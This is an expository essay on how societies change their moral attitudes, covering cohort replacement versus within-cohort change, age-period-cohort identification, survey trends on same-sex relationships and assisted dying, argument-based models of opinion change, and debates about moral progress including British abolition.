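Panel surveys seldom run long enough to show a whole society changing its view. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) report that the share of Americans who thought sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from about 12 per cent in 1973 to about 58 per cent in 2018. Over that period, many of the adults of 1973 died and many people born after 1973 reached adulthood.

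Researchers estimate how much new generations contribute to a rise like this by comparing birth cohorts across repeated cross-sectional surveys, which use a new sample each time.

### Dividing a trend into two parts

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a simple way to do this. The researcher fits one equation to the answers from all the surveys:

approval = constant + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

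Here b is the yearly change in approval among people born in the same year, and c is the difference in approval between people born one year apart who answer the same survey. The two parts of the change are then:

change within cohorts = b × (years between the first and last survey)

cohort replacement = c × (rise in the mean birth year)

The mean birth year of the adult population rises as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. In an ageing population, this mean rises by less than one year per calendar year.

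Suppose approval of some practice rises by 0.4 points a year within cohorts and is 0.3 points higher for each later birth year. Over 20 years, change within cohorts adds 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. If the mean birth year rises by 15 years in that time, the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones adds 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points. Replacement therefore accounts for 36 per cent of the total rise of 12.5 points.

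A cohort's average view can change without anyone in it changing their mind. Immigration can shift the average, and so can deaths, if people with one view tend to live longer than people with another. Real trends are also rarely straight lines, so the estimates of change within cohorts and change from cohort replacement usually don't add up exactly to the change in the raw percentages.

In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) separated individual change from population turnover in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. The effect of turnover was steady, while that of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next. That makes sense, because people die and come of age at a fairly even rate, but the events that change adults' minds occur irregularly.

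### Why the data cannot separate age, period and cohort

Firebaugh's two parts don't show whether ageing, events or upbringing caused the change. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so anyone who knows two of these knows the third. If 70-year-olds in 2018 approve less than 30-year-olds in the same survey, the reason could be their age or their upbringing in the 1950s and 1960s. A researcher could look at what people born in 1948 thought at 30, but those answers would come from 1978, so any difference could be due to ageing or to events since then.

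The problem is easy to see in the equation. Let A be the yearly effect of ageing, P the yearly effect of events, and C the effect of being born a year later. A cohort that lives through another year is also a year older, so its change combines A and P. Somebody born a year later is also a year younger in any given survey, so the difference between them combines C and A:

b = A + P

c = C − A

The surveys supply only b and c, which are 0.4 and 0.3 in the example. Two values are not enough to work out three unknowns, so the researcher has to make an assumption.

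| Assumption | Ageing (A) | Events (P) | Birth year (C) | Points of the 12.5 that come from cohort effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 4.5 (36%) |
| Events have no effect | +0.4 | 0 | +0.7 | 10.5 (84%) |
| Birth year has no effect | −0.3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If events have no effect, people grow more approving as they age, and each cohort starts out much more approving than the one before. If birth year has no effect, people grow less approving as they age, but events raise everyone's approval faster than ageing lowers it. All three accounts fit the survey answers equally well, so a larger sample would not settle which is right. The 36 per cent is the share of the change that came as younger people replaced older ones. We can't tell from it whether the young approve more because of when they grew up or because they are young.

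Researchers have tried less drastic assumptions. Some assume that everyone born within the same five or ten years shares the same cohort effect. This breaks the exact link between the three quantities, but the answer may then depend on where the boundaries between cohorts fall. Others assume that the effect of age follows a particular curve. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) regard every such strategy as a somewhat arbitrary compromise. Fosse and Winship find little agreement on how to analyse these data, despite hundreds of articles on the subject.

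Sudden changes in a trend are easier to interpret than its overall slope. If approval jumps in every age group in the same year, ageing is a poor explanation, because people age at the same rate every year. Knowledge from outside the surveys can also make some assumptions more believable than others.

### Same-sex relationships

Kranjac and Wagmiller applied Firebaugh's method to the answers of 39,772 Americans in the General Social Survey. They analysed the whole period and three shorter ones. They chose 2002 as the last dividing point because Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage soon afterwards.

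| Period | Total change in points | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for 58 per cent of the rise and cohort replacement for 37 per cent. The linear estimates leave the small remainder unexplained. Earlier research, including work by the sociologist Dawn Baunach on same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006, also found that change within cohorts mattered more than replacement. Replacement added between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year in all three periods, while change within cohorts went from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of 1.3. Firebaugh found a similar contrast for gender roles.

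Acceptance barely changed overall before 1991 because younger cohorts were more accepting while existing cohorts became less so. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe the decline within cohorts as an effect of ageing. It could equally have been a period effect, since the AIDS epidemic began in the early 1980s and may have hardened opinion at every age. The later figures give some support to a period effect, because people became more accepting after 1991 even as they aged. If ageing did make them less accepting, events outweighed its effect.

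A steady trend can also result from opposing effects. In *On the Seemingly Relentless Progress in Americans' Support for Free Expression*, Davis tracked tolerance of five kinds of people, including atheists, communists and racists, from 1972 to 2006. Tolerance of all five rose steadily, even though the period and cohort effects had opposite signs.

The share of change due to replacement also depends on the analysis. It rose from 37 to 45 per cent when Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four possible answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Adjusting for changes in the population, including education, religious attendance and political views, reduced the contribution of replacement by 46 per cent but hardly affected change within cohorts. Much of the gap between generations is therefore associated with differences such as more schooling and less churchgoing. This doesn't establish that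 schooling or churchgoing caused the gap, since some people may have stopped going to church because they disagreed with its teaching on sex.

Opinion on same-sex marriage moved at least as far. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld reports that 11.6 per cent of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry in 1988, compared with 59.2 per cent in 2016. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support rose between 2003 and 2013 from 17 to 31 per cent among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among those born after 1980. Both generations became much more supportive over those ten years, but the gap between them didn't close.

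In March 2013, Pew asked people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage why. About a third mentioned knowing someone who was gay, and about a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. These reasons are self-reported, so they are suggestive at most.

### Assisted dying and other sensitive subjects

Generational replacement seems to matter much more for assisted dying. In April 2026 the data scientist Allen Downey analysed a General Social Survey question about whether the law should let doctors painlessly end the life of a patient with an incurable disease if the patient and family request it. Opposition falls from more than 40 per cent in the earliest cohorts to 20 per cent among people born in 2006. After controlling for generational replacement, Downey found that opposition has generally increased since 1990, so replacement accounts for the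 entire decline in opposition. This fits the panel evidence that people over 30 seldom change their view on the question permanently.

Downey divides the trend into cohort and period effects only, so any effect of ageing is counted as one or the other. If people become more wary of assisted dying as they grow old and depend more on doctors, some of the apparent difference between generations is due to age.

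The pattern varies even between closely related questions. Downey also looked at views on whether people have a right to end their own lives in four situations. When the person has an incurable disease, opposition drops from more than 60 per cent in the earliest cohorts to less than 40 per cent among those born after 1950. Opposition declines less across cohorts when the person is bankrupt, has dishonoured the family or is tired of living. Being tired of living is the only situation in which opposition has also fallen noticeably over time for reasons other than generational turnover.

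Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey looked for a general rule about which opinions change through replacement. They took 56 questions from the World Values Survey, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and had 802 people rate how hard it would be for most of their compatriots to discuss each one. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest subjects in most of the countries. For each question, the researchers then calculated:

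τ = variation explained by birth cohort alone / variation explained by birth cohort and survey year together

τ is close to 1 if cohorts never change after youth, and close to 0 if all cohorts hold the same views and move together. Most opinions changed little over the four decades, and sensitive ones did not clearly change more or less than others. But τ tended to be higher for sensitive questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in sensitivity went with an increase in τ of about 0.16 in Mexico and 0.15 in Sweden. Questions with a low τ were mostly about child-rearing and confidence in institutions, such as the armed forces in Japan.

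Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two possible reasons. People may be unwilling to revise their views on sensitive subjects because those views are so central to how they see the world. Or they may talk about them so rarely that they don't find out what others think and have little occasion to reconsider.

Both explanations are reasonable, but τ is not the share of change that comes from replacement. In the invented example, replacement accounts for 36 per cent of the change, yet τ is about 0.87 if the surveys are evenly spaced over the 20 years and birth years in each survey have a standard deviation of 17 years. Each survey includes people born up to 70 years apart, so long-standing disagreement between old and young affects τ far more than 20 years of change does. A high τ on sensitive questions may therefore mean mainly that old and young disagree more about them.

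This also helps to explain an apparent conflict between findings on attitudes to homosexuality. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey find a τ of about 0.67 for its justifiability in the United States, while Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute more than half of the change on a similar question to change within cohorts. Both findings can be right because the studies measure different things.

Broad moral concerns also differ by age, but the evidence that these differences are generational is weak. According to moral foundations theory, moral judgments rest on concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Friesen's *Generational Change?* compared college students with their parents and grandparents. Older generations gave more weight to all five concerns, with the largest gaps on authority and purity. The students might keep their lower scores for life or come to resemble their grandparents,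 and a comparison made at one time can't show which. A follow-up survey suggested that the scores may not be stable even over short periods, which makes them an unreliable sign of a lasting generational difference.

### Why new cohorts start from different views

For generational replacement to change a society, the young must form different views from their elders and keep them. The impressionable years hypothesis holds that people are most open to influence in late adolescence and early adulthood. Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested it in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, using panel surveys of American voters from the 1950s and 1970s. They compared how stable political attitudes were at different ages, allowing for random error in the answers. Stability was lowest between ages 18 and 25, rose sharply after that, and then stayed at about the same level.

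A study of students at Bennington College in Vermont followed people for much longer. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that women from mostly conservative families became more liberal at the college, where the teachers were liberal. Researchers contacted them again around 1960 and in 1984, and most had kept the views they formed as students. But many had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them, and these relationships may have preserved their views as much as anything that became fixed at age 20.

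The hypothesis explains when people form their views, but not which views they form. Downey suggests that the law influences these views, because young people may infer that what is illegal is also wrong. Each cohort that grows up after a practice is legalised would then see less wrong with it.

The timing counts against the law in force during youth as the main explanation for changing views on assisted dying. Opposition to a right to die for people with incurable diseases fell mostly across cohorts born before 1950, and then may have levelled off. Oregon's assisted-dying law, the first in the United States, took effect in 1997, when people born in 1950 were about 47. Younger cohorts were also more accepting of same-sex relationships before any state had legalised same-sex marriage. The law in force during youth might still strengthen a trend already under way. To test this, researchers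 could compare people of the same age who grew up in states that legalised a practice at different times, and separate the effect of growing up under the law from any effect of legalisation on adults.

The division of Germany offers indirect evidence that institutions can have lasting effects on people's values. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that years after reunification, former East Germans still wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. They estimated that the two groups' views would take one to two generations to converge. But the two countries had differed in many ways besides law, so this result can't show how much of the gap was due to law.

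Inglehart attributed differences in values between generations to the material security in which each grew up. From 1970, he asked western Europeans to choose the two most important of four national goals. He classed those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices as materialists, and those who chose giving people more say in government and protecting free speech as postmaterialists. Materialists greatly outnumbered postmaterialists among people who had grown up before or during the Second World War, but the numbers were much closer among those who had grown up in the prosperity that followed.

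Later surveys found that the post-war cohorts did not become steadily more materialist as they reached middle age. This gave Inglehart an answer to the objection that young people are always less concerned with order and prices. The cohorts' answers shifted towards materialism when inflation was high and shifted back when it fell. Critics point out that one of the four goals is about prices, so the questions partly measure worry about current inflation. The political scientists Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and current economic conditions explained the pattern better than childhood prosperity. The effects of education and childhood prosperity are hard to separate because the cohorts that grew up richer also stayed longer at school. The questions also ask about national priorities, which are only loosely related to judgments of right and wrong.

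Another test compares people of the same age who had different experiences. In *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), the economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo made this comparison across regions of the United States. People who lived through a severe regional recession between 18 and 25 were more likely to believe that success depends on luck, and more likely to support redistribution, than people of the same age who grew up elsewhere. Because the comparison holds age and period constant, it is stronger evidence of a formative effect than a gap between generations. It supports the general claim that economic conditions in youth matter, though it concerns economic fairness rather than the freedoms Inglehart had in mind.

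Without a comparison of this kind, it is easy to find some feature of a cohort's childhood to explain its views. Downey finds that trust in other people fell by about 30 percentage points over roughly 60 years of birth cohorts, starting with those born in the 1940s, with almost no period effect. He lists possible causes for successive cohorts, including suburbs, television, crime, cautious parenting and smartphones, but calls the list conjecture. The pattern suggests that people learn early how far to trust others, but it can't show which of these changes lowered trust.

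### What older adults do

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) tested the common assumption that old people are set in their ways or become more conservative. It used 25 rounds of the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004, which covered 46,510 people, according to the University of Vermont's *Aging Liberally*. The questions were about the position of groups such as women and Black Americans, civil liberties for groups such as atheists and gay people, and private matters such as the right to die.

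Attitudes changed significantly within cohorts, both among people aged 18 to 39 and among those aged 60 and over. The older cohorts often changed more, usually towards greater tolerance. But the Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes that both older and younger people became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Older people had started from more conservative positions, so they did not end up more liberal than the young.

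This starting point may partly explain why they moved further. Someone who already supports equal rights for women can't move much more in that direction. Davis found a similar pattern in support for free expression, where the groups that were least tolerant at first changed fastest.

Deaths may also account for some of the change. Suppose 40 of 100 people aged 60 are tolerant. Over the next 20 years, 10 of the tolerant people and 30 of the others die. Half of the survivors are then tolerant, although nobody has changed their mind. This could happen if education makes people more tolerant and helps them live longer. The effect would be much weaker among young people, because few of them die.

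The length of the studies could explain why the results of Danigelis and colleagues seem at odds with the panel surveys, which found that adults rarely change their views for good. The panels covered four years, and this study covered 32. A cohort whose average rises by a quarter of a point a year gains 8 points over 32 years but only 1 point over four, which a panel could easily miss.

### Whether longer lives would slow moral change

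If societies change their values mainly as older people die, medicine that greatly extended life might slow moral change. Firebaugh's formula shows how large the effect could be. The earlier invented example, with 0.4 points a year within cohorts and 0.3 points per birth year, can be recalculated by varying only who dies and who reaches adulthood over 20 years.

| Population | Rise in mean birth year | Change within cohorts | Replacement | Total |
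|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of ages stays the same | 20 years | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| The population ages, as in the first example | 15 years | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Nobody dies, and new adults keep arriving | 10 years | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Nobody dies, and there are no new adults | 0 years | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The third row is for a hypothetical population that starts with equal numbers of adults at every age and in which the same number of people reach adulthood each year. Even if nobody died, approval would rise by more than three-quarters as much as in a population with a constant mix of ages. Replacement would end only if nobody reached adulthood, and approval would still rise by 8 points.

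Longer but finite lives would delay moral change without slowing it permanently. Once lifespans stopped growing and the mix of ages settled, the average birth year would again rise by one year every year. If the average age of adults rose by 20 years, approval would be 6 points lower than otherwise, and a society where approval rises 0.7 points a year would reach any given level almost nine years later. If all the change came from generational replacement, as it appears to for assisted dying, the delay would be the full 20 years.

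This forecast uses only b and c, so it doesn't require separating age, period and cohort effects as long as the trends continue in straight lines. They might not, and nobody has observed how the views of healthy 120-year-olds change. Treatments that slowed ageing might keep people open for longer if they become less open because their brains age, but would make little difference if the reason is that they have already settled most questions.

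Change within cohorts may also depend on young people. Some older Americans came to accept same-sex relationships after a child or grandchild came out. Such experiences would be less common in a population with fewer young people, so the change within cohorts of 0.4 points a year might shrink along with cohort replacement. Danigelis and colleagues can't rule this out, because the older people they studied lived among large younger cohorts.

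Laws and institutions could lag further behind than average opinion does. Judges, legislators and owners of large companies are usually older than the average adult, and longer careers would let them keep their positions longer. A society could limit that delay with fixed terms or retirement ages, even if people lived to 150. Whether it should depends on whether young people's views are better than their elders', which a count of births and deaths can't show.

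## What gives moral change its direction

Opinion on divorce, homosexuality and women's roles has moved in the same direction in many countries for decades, although births, deaths and changes of mind could make a society stricter as easily as more permissive. In *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, Eriksson and Strimling (2015) proposed that moral arguments determine the direction. In the current version of their theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. Opinion should therefore move towards the side with the better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

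### How arguments could move a population

Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. An argument from fairness may persuade a liberal opponent to switch sides, but an argument from purity probably won't persuade a liberal supporter to do so. Conservatives may find either kind of argument persuasive. Early experiments on whether liberals and conservatives differ in this way had mixed results, but *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) found evidence that they do among 375 people who read arguments on nine issues.

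To measure which side has the better arguments, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, questioned 965 people in Greece and the United States. Participants gave their own answer to a moral question. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how well general arguments such as "we should not be cruel" could support that answer, and how well the same arguments could support the opposite one. The researchers calculated:

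argument advantage = average rating of harm, fairness and liberty arguments for an opinion − average rating of the same arguments for the opposite opinion

The opinion that homosexuality can be justified had an advantage of 0.57, compared with 0.20 for abortion and 0.01 for lying. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical ratings, but both groups did so recently, after decades of change. People may have learned to connect gay rights with fairness partly because the campaigners who argued for that connection won.

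In the model, a share q of the population are liberals and the rest are conservatives. In each round, a person has a chance d of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If it differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability s, whichever side the argument favours. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with a probability of only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. If l, c and x are the shares of liberals, conservatives and the whole population who hold the advantaged opinion, then in each round:

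change among liberals = ds × [(1 − l)x − (1 − a)l(1 − x)]

change among conservatives = dsq × (l − c)

Suppose there are 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives, and half of each group approves of some practice. Everyone hears one argument per round, with s at 0.1 and a at 0.6. Of the 5,000 liberals who disapprove, 2,500 hear from someone who approves, and 250 of them switch. Of the 5,000 who approve, 2,500 hear from someone who disapproves, but only 100 switch, so the number of liberals who approve rises by 150. Among conservatives, 250 switch each way. In the next round, people who approve are slightly more common overall, so about 254 conservatives switch to approval and 246 switch away from it.

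Adding the two groups together gives the change in the whole population:

total change = dsqa × l(1 − x)

This can't be negative, so the advantaged opinion never loses ground overall. It gains slowly when few people hold it, faster around the middle, and slowly again when nearly everyone agrees. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) explain in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* that liberals go through this S-shaped curve first, so the gap between the two groups widens and later narrows.

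The model leaves out births and deaths, which is a problem for subjects such as assisted dying, where Downey found that generational replacement accounts for the whole decline in opposition. The theory could still apply if young people use the same arguments to choose between the opinions they hear, but its equations don't describe that process.

### How well the model predicts opinion

The group's first large test, in 2019, used 74 issues from the General Social Survey. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) reports that the liberal position had the better harm and fairness arguments on 64 of them, and that opinion moved towards the liberal position on 58. The size of the advantage in these arguments explained about half of the variation in how opinion changed. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues in the United States* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) reports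 that this measure also predicted trends on 108 British issues, and that opinion moved in very similar ways in the United States and Britain on the 27 issues they shared. Souza found the same relationship on 24 issues in Brazil, using ratings from 462 Brazilians.

The 2025 test covered 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the advantage accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in change. Change was also faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. The table shows some of the successes and failures. The odds are the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't.

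| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in the odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +90% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −21% |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +43% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +70% |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +27% |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −22% |
| Parents may beat their children | −0.28 | +15% |
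| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −32% |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that support for immigrants' rights fell because migration grew and people worried about its economic and social effects, but their model includes neither factor. Of the 33 issues, 30 had an advantage and a change that both differed from zero, and the model predicted the direction of change correctly on 19 of them. Nineteen of the 30 issues concerned sex, marriage, family or abortion, and the model was right on 14 of these, but on only 5 of the other 11. Some of the misses were tiny, and the correlation is respectable because the largest changes mostly went in the predicted direction. Still, the model may mainly describe growing tolerance of how other people live, rather than a general shift toward positions supported by arguments about harm and fairness.

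Forecasting is a harder test than explaining past trends. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions before the release of the 2021 General Social Survey, which covered 60 of their issues. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 per cent of these, compared with 60 per cent for a forecast that extended past trends. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, the same as for the trend forecast and only slightly better than the 5.7 for a forecast of no change.

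The pandemic had forced the survey to switch from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire, which may account for some of the error. The researchers also blamed the attack on the US Capitol and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. When they excluded 14 issues connected to these events, the predicted direction was right for 76 per cent of the remaining issues, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

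More recent polls are a bigger problem for the model. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent in 2026. Among Republicans it fell by 21 points, to 35 per cent, while among Democrats it hardly changed, at 81 per cent. In the model, as long as liberals are ahead of conservatives, conservatives can only move towards the advantaged opinion. But Republicans moved away from it on the issue where the advantage is largest.

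Party is only a rough guide to moral outlook, and some people may have changed their party rather than their opinions. The decline could also be temporary, but it isn't confined to one subject. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the general trend towards permissive views has largely levelled off or reversed, although acceptance of most behaviours remains higher than it was 25 years ago. Defenders of the model who attribute every reversal to outside events need to specify beforehand which events count.

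### Extending values people already hold

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether the opinions that spread are better than the ones they replace. One reason to think the new ones are better is that people are applying their own values more consistently. Singer, who wrote the article on charity that the California students read, made this case in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Someone who defends their conduct to neighbours can't say only "it benefits me", because the neighbours have no reason to accept that. "It benefits our group" works better, until an outsider asks why the group's interests should count for more than anyone else's. The same question arises about nations, races and eventually species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on may not know how far it will take them.

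But consistency alone doesn't determine which view should change, as with the parent whose daughter came out. Someone who favours their own nation can claim that nationality is a relevant difference. Singer needs the further premise that such differences are arbitrary, which his opponents reject.

The circle has also shrunk in some ways. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen points out that modern people often give much less weight than their ancestors did to gods and the dead. Singer could reply that people stopped believing gods existed or the dead had interests, so their values need not have changed. That reply works for an atheist who neglects sacrifices to Zeus, but less well for one who thinks breaking a promise to a dying parent is harmless.

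The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that moral inclusion depends on how safe people are. When disease, scarcity and violent outsiders threaten them, people tend to restrict moral concern to their own group. In safer conditions, they are freer to examine their norms and include others. Material security plays a similar role in Inglehart's theory, but Buchanan and Powell are mainly concerned with who counts morally. On their account, inclusion is fragile, and a government can reverse it by convincing people that foreigners are dangerous and carry disease.

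Good conditions can't be enough, because British and American slaveholders lived in considerable comfort. Comfort also doesn't show that an inclusive judgment is correct. People who feel safe might think more clearly, or they might just be more generous, like someone who has won a lottery. Buchanan and Powell consider inclusion an improvement when it removes exclusions that people can't justify, so their view also relies on Singer's premise.

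### Convergence on moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, moral change could resemble scientific progress, with people gradually correcting their mistakes. Evolutionary debunkers object that natural selection shaped human moral attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as caring for one's own children. In her view, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched moral truths that had no influence on who survived.

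Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that people have moved away from the attitudes evolution would favour. Over the centuries, many societies turned against slavery, judicial torture, conquest and the subordination of women, and came to regard people as moral equals. Natural selection would more likely have produced loyalty to one's own tribe, and genes can't have changed fast enough to explain the shift. Local culture also can't easily explain why such different societies moved in the same direction. Huemer concludes that the best explanation is that people were overcoming their biases and getting closer to moral truth.

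The data from 94 societies support Huemer's claim about direction. Strimling and colleagues randomly split the societies into two groups 300 times, and the correlation between the two groups' patterns of change was never below 0.57. But the strength of Huemer's argument depends on how independently the societies changed.

Suppose a society has an 80 per cent chance of adopting a moral view if the view is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. If one society adopts the view, the odds that it is true double. If ten societies adopt it independently, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double. Real societies fall between these cases, because trade, empire, migration and mass media spread ideas, and rising wealth affected many countries at once. In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2020), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster argues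 that causes like these can explain moral convergence without any moral truth.

The argument-advantage model is another such explanation. It assumes only that people respond to arguments about harm and fairness, whether or not those arguments are sound. A realist can suggest that almost everyone responds to them because harm and unfairness really are bad. A debunker can answer that people who ignored injuries and cheating left fewer descendants. This returns the two sides to their original disagreement, so convergence seems to give realism some support, but less than Huemer claims.

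### Solving problems of living together

Philip Kitcher thinks moral progress is possible without already existing moral truths to discover. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggests that ethics began as a kind of social technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably, and the resulting quarrels threatened the group. They agreed on rules that made people take others' wishes into account more often. In his view, moral change is progress when it solves such problems better, just as a new pump is progress if it moves water better, even though there is no perfect pump for it to approach.

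This explains why people might value fairness wherever they have to live together, which would account for some of the similarity between societies. But it is hard to decide what counts as a solution. A ruling class can keep the peace by terrifying everyone else, and a caste system may reduce quarrels by teaching people to expect very little. Kitcher can say that such societies ignore the wishes of the people at the bottom, so the original problem remains. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he therefore emphasises discussion that includes everyone a decision affects.

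That answer, though attractive, goes beyond the need to stop quarrels. A group strong enough to ignore outsiders may have no practical problem with them. Farmed animals cannot join the discussion or threaten the peace, yet Rachels's argument about their suffering persuaded some students. Kitcher has to explain why their suffering is a problem for ethics to solve. If he answers "because it matters", he is giving much the same answer as Singer would.

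### Drift, and how the past would judge the present

Moral change might also be value drift, meaning change that doesn't track reasons, evidence or improvement. The economist Robin Hanson worries that a harmful change in values can now spread a long way before anything corrects it, and his main example is falling birth rates. He argues that cultures used to compete under pressure from war, famine and disease, so harmful customs tended to disappear along with the people who had them. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they are rich and mostly at peace, and their values change quickly.

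In his Overcoming Bias post *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, Hanson suggests that a mistake about status could explain wider moral circles and less violence. People may have evolved to judge their status partly by their wealth. Almost everyone in a rich country is wealthy by historical standards, so people there may act as though they had high status. Buchanan and Powell also think favourable conditions lead people to include others, but they believe those conditions allow people to reason well, whereas Hanson suspects the conditions mislead them.

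Strimling and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the changes in surveyed opinion in an earlier and a later period, which is strong evidence against drift in the sense of random wandering. The result doesn't rule out Hanson's proposal, because a shared mistake about status could also push opinion steadily in one direction. A better reply is that a custom can help a culture survive without being good. A society that kept girls out of school and married them off at 14 might well have more children, but few people would call that moral progress. Hanson can answer that values don't last if nobody is left to hold them, which is a reason to care about survival but not to treat it as the only measure.

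Judging the past by present values can make random change look like progress, a bias that becomes clear when we ask, as Armstrong does, how people of the past would judge the present. Suppose a society's view on some scale moves one unit up or down at random in each generation. The typical distance between two generations' views is the square root of the number of generations separating them, so it is 2 units after four generations and 4 units after sixteen. People who judged the past by their own views would think their ancestors more mistaken the further back they looked and conclude that morality had steadily improved, while their ancestors would see a steady decline in the same history.

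A devout English villager from 1700 would probably admire modern medicine and the rarity of famine, and might approve of how we care for orphans and disabled people. The same villager would be appalled by empty churches, easy divorce and the number of old people living alone. Some of the villager's moral views might change with better information. A villager who wanted to hang witches would have no reason to do so after learning that nobody can cast spells. But no discovery would obviously reconcile them to empty churches. By the villager's standards, the last three centuries brought both gains and losses, and modern people need an argument, not just a different opinion, to dismiss the losses.

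### The abolition of British slavery

Defenders of moral progress most often cite the end of British slavery. British ships carried more than three million Africans into slavery. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the trade. Within months, more than 10,000 people in Manchester had signed a petition against it, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

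The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being profitable. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade figures to show that the slave colonies were valuable and still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. If he is right, economic decline can't explain the ban. Drescher's later work stressed the size of the popular movement and a contradiction in British life, where people assumed that nobody at home could be bought and sold but accepted slavery across the ocean. Campaigners asked why an ocean should make a difference, which is the kind of question Singer has in mind.

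But the contradiction had existed for more than a century without causing a mass movement. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that many Britons had disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it, and that the American Revolution turned this dislike into a campaign. The rebels claimed to be fighting for liberty, their British critics pointed to the slaves they owned, and the Americans replied that British merchants had sold them those slaves. The dispute made slavery a test of national virtue. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade was a way to restore the country's reputation, and Quakers and evangelicals also had religious reasons to take up the cause. Brown doubts that abolition was bound to happen when it did. Without the war, the planters of Jamaica and Virginia might have stayed in one empire and defended slavery together.

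The Netherlands was rich, largely Protestant and proud of its liberty, and it had no slavery at home. Yet it had no mass antislavery movement comparable to Britain's, and it did not abolish slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. The principles were evidently not enough. This fits both Brown's account and Drescher's, since both gave the British movement a central role. The two historians disagree more about how much the outcome depended on events that could have gone differently than about what happened.

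In the argument-advantage model, the case against slavery had a large advantage all along, but d was close to zero because few people heard it. The petitioners raised d. The arguments could then have determined which way opinion moved, even if luck determined when. Defenders of slavery did use arguments about harm, claiming for example that the enslaved lived better than English labourers, but these were hard to maintain once former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of their lives.

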